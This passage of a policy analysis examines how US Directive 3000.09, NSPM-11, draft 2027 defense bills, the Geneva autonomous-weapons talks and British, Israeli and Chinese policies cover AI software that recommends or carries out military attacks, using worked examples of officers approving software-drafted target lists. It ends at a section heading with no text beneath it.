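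Lundgren and Wood think that even the existing formula is too broad for most purposes. It covers landmines and missiles that home in on radar, and it might cover a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and posts messages to them. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI often do not apply to another, so rules should specify which type they cover. A narrow definition also has dangers. Britain's defense ministry once called a system "autonomous" only if it could understand higher-level intent, which allowed the ministry to state that the country had no fully autonomous weapons.

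Lundgren and Wood would start from a broad base definition and add modules as needed, such as the degree of autonomy, the functions it applies to and the kind of target. Their base definition of an autonomous *system* does not require the system to be a weapon. Orchestration software could then be described as autonomous in matching weapons to targets but not in choosing the targets or ordering attacks. That description would be more useful to a commander than a yes or no on whether the software is autonomous.

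Another problem is that the Directive's definition and the CSIS one both depend on what a system *can* do. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview that Tan cites, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final decision to attack. The Altius could therefore count as an autonomous weapon because of its capability, even though it is used as a semi-autonomous one. This gap between capability and use could be wider for software, since an update might give thousands of copies a new capability overnight. Classifying each mode that a unit is allowed to use would probably be better than classifying the product once.

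Tan wants to keep the Directive's categories and tighten them. The Directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Tan asks the Pentagon to specify how tightly bounded a group must be. Tan also says the update should make clear which category covers AI that plans and carries out actions in several steps.

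Tan's paper and the CSIS paper disagree less than their titles suggest, because Tan also expects autonomy to move from single weapons into networks of platforms. Tan's approach suits software that waits for approval, where most of the doubt is about what the approval covers. The CSIS definition is better for software that attacks without approval, provided the Pentagon drops the phrase about anything that can lead to a kill.

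### Five borderline cases

The table applies the three tests to five ways of setting up software that drafts attacks and shows them on a screen to an officer with engagement authority.

| Arrangement | Level of automation | Approval test | Function test | Judgment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer chooses from a ranked target list | 2 or 3 | Decision aid | Decision aid | Usually a decision aid |
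| The software recommends one pairing and carries it out if the officer approves | 5 | Decision aid | Decision aid | Depends on time and alternatives |
| The officer approves forty pairings together, with ten minutes to review them | 5 | Decision aid | Decision aid | Probably autonomous in effect |
| The software attacks unless the officer vetoes within thirty seconds | 6 | Autonomous | Autonomous | Depends on workload |
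| The software changes the pairing after approval and attacks | 7 for the change | Depends on what the approval covered | Depends on whether the target changes | Autonomous in effect if the risk changes |

The ranked list is the easiest case to classify as a decision aid, because the officer picks the target. It could become an autonomous function if standing orders required officers to attack targets in the order listed, because the ranking rule would then determine the target and the officer would only be following it.

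When the software recommends a single pairing, whether the officer makes a real decision depends largely on what else the officer can do. An officer who has twenty minutes, good images and the option of asking for another weapon is making a real decision. But if the screen shows only weapon Y, which endangers the farm, and hides weapon X, which does not, the officer can protect the farm only by letting the launcher go.

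The batch of forty has the same level of automation as the single pairing and gets the same result under the approval and function tests. But in the batch, the officer has an average of 15 seconds for each pairing. Suppose four of the forty are mistakes, and the officer has time to study only twenty, including two of the mistakes. The officer removes those two and approves the other 38, so the force attacks 36 valid targets and two wrong ones.

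Now suppose the same officer has only a veto, with the same total time. The officer cancels the two mistakes, the countdown runs out on everything else, and the force again attacks 36 valid targets and two wrong ones. The approval test puts these two arrangements on opposite sides of the line, although they lead to exactly the same strikes. The result would differ if pairings that nobody had studied simply lapsed. The force would then attack 18 valid targets and no wrong ones, and 18 valid targets would escape. (All of this assumes that the officer judges every studied pairing correctly, which is generous.)

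A veto can involve more judgment than an approval. Thirty seconds to veto an attack on one target is twice the average time per target in the batch, and may be plenty for an officer who has watched the launcher for an hour. If forty of these countdowns run at once, the officer has an average of three-quarters of a second per target. There is still good reason to regulate vetoes more strictly, because the attack goes ahead if the radio link fails or the officer is distracted. But for a ship with a missile coming toward it, holding fire by default might be more dangerous.

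The tests' results differ most for automatic re-pairing. Suppose the commander approved weapon X against the launcher, but the aircraft carrying it turns back and the software sends weapon Y instead. A person has approved this attack if the approval covered the target, but not if it covered the whole engagement plan, including the weapon. The change makes little difference under the American form of the function test, which concerns who selects the target, because the target is the same. The new attack fails the judgment test because nobody with authority weighed the danger that weapon Y poses to the farm. The commander could have avoided this by approving in advance a switch to any weapon that posed no expected danger to civilians.

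Re-pairing can also change the target. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is uncertain whether the original approval allows the drones to hunt for them one by one. Formally, an operator has selected every tank in the formation, but the software must now work out which tanks in the area belonged to it. The operator, who approved an attack on a column in the open, may also never have considered a tank parked beside a house.

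## How does DoD Directive 3000.09 treat software that recommends?

The Directive, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, has no category for software that recommends attacks. It applies to any such software that is part of a weapon system, and its requirements are lighter if a person selects the targets. A program that sends nothing to a weapon appears to fall outside the policy, even if it planned the whole attack.

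NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the policy. As of December 6, the Pentagon did not appear to have published the new version or announced a delay. The text in force therefore still seems to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023. (Recent documents refer to a secretary of war because the department now uses "Department of War" as a secondary name, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).)

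The 2023 directive revises a 2012 policy, and two reviews found that little had changed. Kahn's (2023) favorable review, *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, concluded that the new version mainly made the policy clearer. Human Rights Watch (2023) was critical, finding that the revision did not radically change the original and was an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. Most of the directive's terms suit a missile or drone that finds its own target, so it is harder to see how they apply to software at a headquarters.

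### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The glossary does not define "appropriate".

A weapon can meet this rule even if its users exercise very little judgment, because the rule only requires that the design allow them to do so. Under other provisions, the military services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise this judgment. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

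The rule also doesn't require anyone to approve each shot. A commander exercises judgment over the use of force when deciding where and for how long a weapon may search for targets, and the Department of Defense requires weapons to stay within those limits. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within them, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

Many people nevertheless believe that the Directive requires a human in the loop. In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS that, under the Directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The current version, from 2023, does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", and it sets out how senior officials can approve weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had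 already corrected the same mistake about the 2012 version, which neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop.

The official may have been describing what US forces do in practice. In the same statement to NOTUS, the official mentioned a policy of keeping a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which could rest on other rules or on habit. The Directive itself also gives some basis for the belief, because a weapon whose operator selects the targets can skip the most demanding approval process. Program managers therefore have good reason to keep a person in the loop, and to describe a system that way even when the person does little.

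### What software may do while a person selects

The category of semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator selects, leaves a lot of room for software. The Department of Defense lists several functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may automate:

- acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets
- cueing potential targets to operators, which means drawing attention to them
- prioritizing selected targets
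- timing when to fire
- guiding a munition onto a selected target in the last part of its flight

All of this applies only if the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. In the launcher example, software could spot the vehicle in the wood, recognize it as a launcher, alert an officer and choose the moment to fire. The weapon would still be semi-autonomous if the officer selected the launcher as the target.

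Orchestration software does not fit this list very well. The entry on prioritizing refers to targets that an operator has already selected, but orchestration software often ranks candidates before anyone selects them. The list also doesn't mention matching targets with weapons. But the list is open-ended, and a Pentagon lawyer could reasonably interpret it to cover both functions.

But weapon matching can also affect civilians, and the glossary reserves only the choice of target for the operator. In the earlier example, weapon X posed no expected danger to the farm near the launcher and weapon Y did. If the officer selected the launcher and the software picked weapon Y, the weapon would still be semi-autonomous, even though the software had made the choice that endangered the farm.

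The directive also defines "target selection" awkwardly, as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Software that puts the launcher at the top of a strike list arguably does this. The better reading is that the software identifies a *potential* target, and the officer selects it by deciding to attack. Otherwise it would make little sense for the directive to permit automated cueing.

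On that reading, almost everything depends on the officer's decision. The Directive sets no minimum time for that decision, but it does limit how vague the decision can be. A class of targets, such as every tank of a particular model, does not count as a specific target group, so an officer cannot select "all launchers in the province" and leave the software to find them. But an officer who approves a list of forty particular launchers has formally selected forty individual targets, even if the officer had only ten minutes, as in the earlier example.

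The rules on screens and data offer more protection. Operators must be able to understand the interface readily, and it must give clear feedback on the system's status. It should, for instance, show which actions the operator performs and which the system does. The relevant personnel must also be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. An officer could reasonably cite that provision when asking what weight a program gives to civilian harm. The provision gives weaker support for demanding the 117 plans that the software left off the screen, because the Directive doesn't require a weapon to display alternatives.

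### Senior review and its exemptions

The Directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes *operator-supervised* weapons, which act on their own but let a person override them. A system that attacks unless an officer vetoes within thirty seconds is therefore autonomous under the Directive.

An operator-supervised weapon must be designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon fails. A veto button alone isn't enough. If the countdown to veto an attack is too short for anyone to read the screen, the weapon probably wouldn't qualify.

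Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Early research needs neither approval. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that both reviews come after a program moves beyond science and technology work.

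At each review, the officials must check, among other things, how well the weapon's design allows for human judgment, the risks to people and things that are not targets, the test plans or results, and a legal review. Fielding covers any operational use, however the Pentagon acquired the weapon, so calling a weapon a prototype would not exempt it from the second review if troops were using it in a war. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

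The Directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review. The table applies the exemptions to the port under enemy missile attack.

| Exempt weapon | Main conditions | Possible example at the port |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | No mode in which it is intended to act autonomously | A rocket battery fires at a launcher that an officer selected |
| Supervised defense of bases with personnel, or of crewed ships and vehicles | Objects only, in local defense against urgent or mass attacks | Interceptors fire at missiles approaching the port |
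| Supervised defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles | Objects only | A gun protects an uncrewed patrol boat from drones |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapon | Objects only, under the Pentagon's rules on non-lethal weapons | A jammer disrupts the enemy radar |

The second exemption matters for kill webs because it includes *networked* defense, in which the weapon may be somewhere other than the base it protects. Software could match incoming missiles with interceptors at several sites, and fire them under supervision, without senior review. Bombing the launcher in the wood might protect the port just as well, but it is hard to describe as local defense that intercepts an attack.

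These weapons are exempt only from the senior review, so the requirements on human judgment, testing, interfaces and care in use still apply. Those requirements also seem to apply when the deputy secretary of defense waives the reviews for urgent military need, because the waiver covers the section on senior review and the paragraph that requires it, but not the paragraph on human judgment.

Outsiders can't easily tell how the review process works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it or would. Its *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (June 2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming.

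### One program in three arrangements

Suppose the Pentagon buys a program that ranks the enemy's radar, command post, fuel dump and launcher as targets and matches each with a weapon. A headquarters could use the same program in three ways.

| Arrangement | Likely status | What applies | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program drafts a plan, and staff officers send any orders | Outside the Directive | The exclusion of systems that are not weapon systems | What "weapon system" includes |
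| An officer selects each target, and the program sends the fire order | Semi-autonomous | Rules on judgment, testing and interfaces, without senior review | Who the operator is, and who tests the whole network |
| The program selects targets and sends fire orders by itself | Autonomous | The same rules, plus two senior reviews | Which later changes need a new review |

The Directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. That would ordinarily exclude a program on a staff officer's computer that only produces a plan. There is some doubt about the term "weapon system", which the Department of Defense leaves to its general dictionary of military terms. NATO's definition includes equipment and services related to the weapon, and on a similarly broad reading a planning tool might count as related equipment. But the drafters presumably meant the exclusion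 to cover some systems, and a tool with no connection to a weapon is an obvious candidate.

The tool would still be subject to the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which apply to the department's AI in general. They call for personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and care, and for the department to test its AI within defined uses. The commander who uses the tool must also follow the law of war. But these obligations are much looser than the Directive's. The Directive would not require anyone to certify the planners' training or run its tests on the program.

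The Directive therefore requires realistic testing against an enemy who tries to defeat the system if a ranking algorithm is inside a missile battery's control system. It requires no testing of the same algorithm if it runs on a laptop beside the battery and an officer copies the target from one screen to the other, even though a mistaken ranking could send a missile to the same wrong building in both cases.

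Senior reviewers may still look at a planning tool if it prepares missions for an autonomous weapon, because they must verify that the weapon's design allows human judgment in the "planning and employment processes" that its developers envision. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, so it doesn't cover tools that plan attacks with them.

**The tool connected to launchers.** In the second arrangement, an officer selects the launcher in the wood as the target and the program sends the order to a rocket battery. The program and the battery together appear to be a semi-autonomous weapon system. They need testing, a suitable interface and a legal review, but not approval from the three senior officials. The program's managers must document why the system is exempt from that approval before formal development and again before fielding. Maven's automatic transfer of approved fire orders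 to artillery units resembles this arrangement, although its status under the Directive is not public.

The glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. In the port example, the officer who selects the target may be at a headquarters many miles from the battery's crew. If only the crew are operators, they should be selecting the target, but they may have received only coordinates. It makes more sense to treat the officer as an operator of the combined system. The software is then part of that system and has to be tested along with the launcher.

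Under the Directive, the service or agency responsible for a weapon designs and tests it. It is less obvious who should test a kill web as a whole, because the program may belong to the Air Force, the battery to the Army and the drone that found the launcher to the Marines. Each could test its own part properly and still miss a fault that appears only when the parts work together, such as a difference in how two systems record the time of a sighting.

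The number of combinations makes this worse. After a weapon's first operational tests, the Pentagon's testing director can order more testing of each new or revised "operating state", meaning the system's status. Even the small network described earlier allowed 3,000 chains against a single target, too many to test each one realistically. If testers instead treated the whole network as having one operating state, they might never try the combination that fails.

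**Automatic execution.** In the third arrangement, the program selects a target and sends the fire order without waiting for a person. If it does this against the launcher in the wood, the combined system is autonomous and needs both senior reviews. The exemption for the second arrangement no longer applies, because adding autonomy to an existing weapon can itself require a review. The Directive also requires combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, to get approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. A unit therefore could not properly change this setting on its own during a battle.

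The program and the battery are best treated as one weapon system that selects and engages targets. A contractor might argue that neither is an autonomous weapon, because the battery fires only at coordinates it receives and the program isn't a weapon. But an operator must be a person, so coordinates from the program don't count as an operator's selection, and the battery can't qualify as semi-autonomous by following them.

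The argument is stronger if the battery fires unguided rockets, because the Directive does not apply to unguided munitions. That exclusion was probably meant for the rocket, which cannot choose a target after launch, and not for the software that aims and fires it. But the text does not address unguided rockets that are aimed and fired by sophisticated software, and a kill web could contain many of them.

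The directive requires a new review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Developers may change an algorithm every few weeks, so someone has to judge when small changes have added up to a substantial one. The list of changes that trigger a review also doesn't include adding another weapon to the network. Connecting a battery that fires much larger warheads could greatly increase the danger to people nearby without changing the algorithm or the targets.

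The Directive is also unclear about software with an automatic mode that nobody is supposed to use. It defines an autonomous weapon by what the weapon can do, but it defines a semi-autonomous weapon, and the matching exemption, by how people intend the weapon to work. Suppose the contractor delivers the port's program with automatic execution locked. The program could fire by itself if someone changed a line in a file, but the Pentagon intends an officer to select every target. The exemption probably applies if a locked mode doesn't count as a mode of operation, but reviewers would have good reason to ask who can unlock it.

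If the software switches from weapon X to weapon Y after approval, the system remains semi-autonomous because the target hasn't changed. But the Department of Defense's definition of an "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Semi-autonomous weapons must also stay within operational limits consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. If the commander approved the attack because X posed no danger to a nearby farm, the program should request approval again before sending Y. It can do so only if someone has entered the commander's concern about the farm as a limit the program can recognize.

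### NSPM-11 and the dispute with Anthropic

NSPM-11 leaves the Pentagon free to answer these questions in different ways. In it, the White House calls for an update to the Directive that keeps pace with AI and ensures "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. It also criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The Pentagon could follow the memorandum by extending the Directive to planning software, shortening the reviews, or both.

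The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of *individuals* who exercise authority, direction and control, so a program cannot be part of it. But it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A program that struck targets while an officer watched might meet that standard, and so might one whose mistakes became visible only after the first strike.

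The White House ordered a separate policy on the use of AI in national security systems, due within the same 90 days, and a classified annex on sensitive matters. Either could cover a stand-alone planning tool, even if it isn't a weapon system. The memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security, which could help with testing a whole network.

In a June 12 letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, questioned whether a 90-day revision allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire involving targeting recommendations as well as autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An incident could also lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights, and Gallego warned that an enemy might trigger one by manipulating a hastily fielded system.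 He asked for answers by June 26 and had not received a reply when NOTUS spoke to him about a week after the letter. Horowitz was less worried about the revision, expecting the military to want reliable weapons in any case.

The memorandum followed the Pentagon's February 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which Just Security linked partly to fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted to keep its restriction on using its model for such weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be able to use the model for any lawful purpose. Without naming Anthropic, NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that US forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year.

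The military reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran. According to NOTUS, models such as Claude analyze large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets. If officers then selected the targets, this use was much closer to a decision aid than to an autonomous weapon. A restriction on fully autonomous weapons would not by itself have ruled it out, and the Directive might not have applied to it either.

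### The bills in Congress

Both chambers have drafted provisions on planning software for the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. The House provision, section 1513, was in the bill that the House Armed Services Committee approved (JED, *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The full House passed its version of the act 216 to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026), but such provisions can change between committee and final passage. In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784. Congress did not appear to have agreed on a final text by December 6.

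Section 1513 would fill the gap for stand-alone tools by ordering the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about the use of force. The fuller wording in Air & Space Forces Magazine expressly includes systems for operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendation. Bryan Clark told the magazine that this would be a "big change" because the Pentagon would need some form of governance for the programs it had used to plan strikes on Iran.

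Under this clause, all three arrangements at the port would need rules, and the policy would now cover the officer who copies a target from a laptop. It would clearly also cover the choice between weapons X and Y, because that choice is weaponeering.

The clause may also be too broad. Its verbs are joined by "or", so it covers any program that merely *supports* a decision about force. Weather forecasts and tanker aircraft schedules both support the decision to send a bomber. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the new requirements would be "risk-informed", so the Pentagon could presumably apply light requirements to a weather program and reserve heavy testing for one that ranks targets. Dropping "support" would be simpler, since "materially influence" already covers the programs that matter.

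The House committee left most of the substance to the Pentagon. Its summary calls for requirements on approval, oversight, testing, human involvement, auditability and operational use, and for quick rechecks of systems when they change. It does not specify how much human involvement is enough, so the Pentagon could write useful rules, such as a limit on how many targets one officer may approve in an hour, or require only an annual sign-off. William Bender, a retired Air Force general and former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that using AI in mission and target planning calls for congressional oversight, but he worried that officials might be slow to loosen the restrictions as the software improved.

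The Senate draft is more direct. As NOTUS describes it, the bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without incorporating "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase comes almost unchanged from the Directive, which requires a weapon's designers to make judgment possible. The Senate's rule would require that human judgment actually be used in planning an attack, whether or not the software was part of a weapon. An officer who approved forty targets without looking could break that rule even if the weapon met the Directive's design requirement.

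The Senate bill does not explain what counts as appropriate judgment, so officers and lawyers would still have to argue about it after a bad strike. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law the central role of humans in decisions about force. A statute would at least be harder to change than the Directive, which the Pentagon can reissue by itself and must now review every year. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, cautioned against fixed rules because new technology can make a policy outdated within six months.

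The two drafts also differ on reporting mistakes. The Senate bill would write some of the Directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Suppose the port's program wrongly labels a warehouse as the command post, an officer approves the strike and the bomb hits the warehouse. The Senate bill might not require the Pentagon to report this, because no autonomous weapon was involved. In section 1501 of its bill, the House Armed Services Committee proposed a wider program to report, track and analyze incidents that arise from the Pentagon's AI systems in general, from development through operation. That program would suit the warehouse strike better, if investigators recognized that the error began with the software and not with the officer.

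## Do international rules and other states' policies cover such software?

No treaty deals specifically with planning software, though Congress may extend American rules to it. The law of war applies to every attack, including one that software planned. Governments are working on new rules for autonomous weapons, but those rules would mostly leave out software that waits for a person's approval. A 2023 political declaration on military AI does cover such software, but it isn't binding.

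### What the Geneva talks cover

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The treaty's members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 in a formal group of governmental experts, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The group works by consensus, so one government can block a sentence that all the others support.

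From 2024 to 2026 the group spent 30 days of formal meetings drafting "elements of an instrument", which governments could later turn into a treaty or something weaker. It adopted them on September 4, 2026. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said a week later that they include a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, a requirement for human judgment and control, and measures on risk and accountability.

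The definition, in paragraph 25 of the group's report, covers a combination of "one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari, a legal scholar at the University of Exeter, examines the definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

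A program that can only recommend attacks does not meet this definition by itself, because nothing happens until a person acts on the recommendation. A program that sends the fire order once an officer approves also seems to fall outside the definition, as long as it cannot skip the approval.

That condition is important because of the word "capable". On the last evening of the talks, the chair stated for the record that what matters is what a system can do, not what it was designed for. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on purpose, according to a transcript published by the United Nations. The port's program and its rocket battery might therefore together count as an autonomous weapon even with the program's automatic mode locked, although the Directive probably exempts the locked program from senior review. A government could reply that a locked system isn't capable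 of attacking by itself, and the text is unclear on this point.

The chair also explained that a system apparently falls outside the definition if it attacks only a target, or a specific group of targets, that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. Giving the system a class of targets to search for is not enough to exclude it. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three Ukrainians in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. Because they chose a category of target and left the drone to find one, the drone would probably count as an autonomous weapon.

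This reading is clearer than the Directive about officers at a distant headquarters, because it expressly includes the people who plan an attack. It is less clear about target lists drafted by software. An officer who hurries through forty targets has still formally chosen them all, as under the Directive. But the chair's example was a formation that the personnel had identified, which suggests they must do more than sign a list.

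### Could a planning tool become part of a weapon?

A planning tool that isn't an autonomous weapon might still be a component of one. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean parts the weapon needs to work. A military weather station would not qualify, because a missile battery can fire without the station's data. The final text requires only that the components be "operating together".

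The chair told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. Writing on EJIL: Talk!, Sari doubts this, because the combination of components that counts as an autonomous weapon in a kill web can change with the circumstances. Read literally, the definition could include a sensor that is merely capable of contributing to an attack by such a weapon. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon. According to Sari, nobody knows whether the group intended this.

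Probably few governments meant to go that far, and the chair's explanation counts against the widest reading. But even under a moderate reading, the port's planning tool could go from an ordinary staff program to part of an autonomous weapon within hours, if someone connected its output to a battery that fires without approval.

Another change narrowed the definition. In November 2024 the group provisionally agreed on wording that covered systems able to "identify and/or select" a target and then engage it. The 2026 version requires a system to be able to identify, select and engage. Suppose an analyst confirms that each vehicle is a launcher, and software then picks which launchers to attack and fires. The 2024 wording would cover this arrangement, but the 2026 wording might not, unless the software could also identify the launchers itself.

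### The wording on automation bias

In its draft *Rolling text* (December 2025), the GGE on LAWS says that states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A separate line covers unintended bias, including bias in data sets. Both provisions use "should", which is weaker than the "must" used for some other duties. An earlier version asked states to "detect, correct or mitigate" bias, according to the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will.

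The campaign Stop Killer Robots called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias. The group may since have changed the December wording. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

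Whatever its final form, a duty of this kind applies to autonomous weapons, where automation bias can affect the commander who launches the weapon or the operator who supervises it. It would not apply to a headquarters where officers approve software's recommendations all day, although automation bias is at least as dangerous there.

Under the December draft, states should also ensure that an autonomous weapon cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention. This rule would matter for changes made after approval. A switch from weapon X to weapon Y, which endangers the farm, could well count as a significant modification, depending on whether the parameters included civilian harm or only the target, the area and the time.

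Turkey put a looser interpretation on record before the group adopted its report. It said the text allows autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorized. It also said the references to human judgment and control neither create a new legal standard nor require constant, direct human control at every phase. Other governments may read the text differently, but Turkey's statement indicates that the consensus left questions about human control unsettled.

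### The decision of November 21, 2026

The treaty's 128 member states met in November to decide what to do with the experts' text. After five days of talks, they agreed on November 21 to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. Some governments had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

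States did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. Most wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Austria had argued that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would resolve nothing.

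The decision also leaves open which weapons the instrument will forbid and which it will only regulate. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, expects that to be settled in the next two years. The definition in paragraph 25 is a working description that could change by later agreement. Software that recommends attacks is not the stated subject of the new process, though a government could propose adding it.

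The campaign Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, pointed out that armed forces were already using AI in the targeting cycle. Human Rights Watch had been more hopeful in September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it regretted what the experts had left out but considered their text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

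### The Red Cross on weapons and on decision aids

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, wants binding limits on autonomous weapons. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) called for a ban on those that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missile launchers. A house occupied by soldiers would not qualify, because it is a military target only while they use it. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict. On November 18, during the conference, it again urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

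The ICRC has not asked for a ban on decision support systems. In its April 2025 submission to the UN secretary-general on military AI, it argued that they should support human judgment, not replace it. The ICRC has long accepted that such software could help commanders protect civilians by collecting and analyzing information faster, but it has also warned that relying too heavily on the software's output could lead to worse decisions and violations of the law.

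The ICRC has good reason to treat autonomous weapons and decision aids differently. Restricting an autonomous weapon to military objects limits what it can attack after launch. The same restriction on a decision aid would stop it from helping an officer with harder cases, such as an occupied house, where more information about who is inside may save lives. But the ICRC's approach to decision aids relies on officers actually using their judgment, so it is harder to verify.

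### The Political Declaration

The broadest international text on the subject is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department published in its current form in November 2023. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including Britain but not China or Russia. The State Department said that military AI includes weapons, decision support systems, and programs for routine tasks such as payroll.

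Several of its commitments would therefore apply to a planning tool on a staff officer's laptop, which the Directive seems to leave out. Endorsing states should define the tool's uses, test it for those uses, and have senior officials oversee it if its use could have serious consequences. They should also train the people who use the tool or approve its use to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Unlike the Geneva draft, this wording covers staff who work with the tool's recommendations.

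The declaration creates no legal obligations, inspections or penalties. A state that endorsed it could give its officers a short training course, let them approve targets at any speed and still claim that it had complied. Blanchard and Bruun list other general efforts on military AI, including a December 2024 resolution of the UN General Assembly and a series of international summits. These efforts also cover decision aids, but they are not binding.

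### Britain, Israel and China

National policies can be more specific, because a government doesn't need anyone else's consent. Britain, Israel and China have taken quite different approaches.

Britain covers recommendation software through general principles. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, applies its ethical principles to all military AI, "from battlespace to back office". People must be responsible for an AI system and able to exercise judgment over its outcomes. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement". It sets no minimum for the time or information a person must have before approving a recommendation. How policy covers such software is becoming a practical question for Britain, whose 2025 defense review announced a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons.

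In 2024 statements about the software it used in Gaza, the Israeli military called these systems tools for intelligence analysts. It said its directives require an analyst to examine each proposed target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. As described, this requirement is stricter than the British policy because it assigns a defined task to a particular person. But the military does not appear to have published the directives, and officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine described far more cursory checks.

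China's published positions focus on weapons. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, operate without human control throughout their task and cannot be stopped once started. Software that waits for approval falls well outside that description, as does almost any weapon that can be switched off. China's 2021 position paper on military AI is broader and calls for human control of weapon systems, but it has no separate rule for software that recommends attacks. In Geneva in September 2026, China supported developing rules under the convention by consensus.

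### Should a treaty include decision aids?

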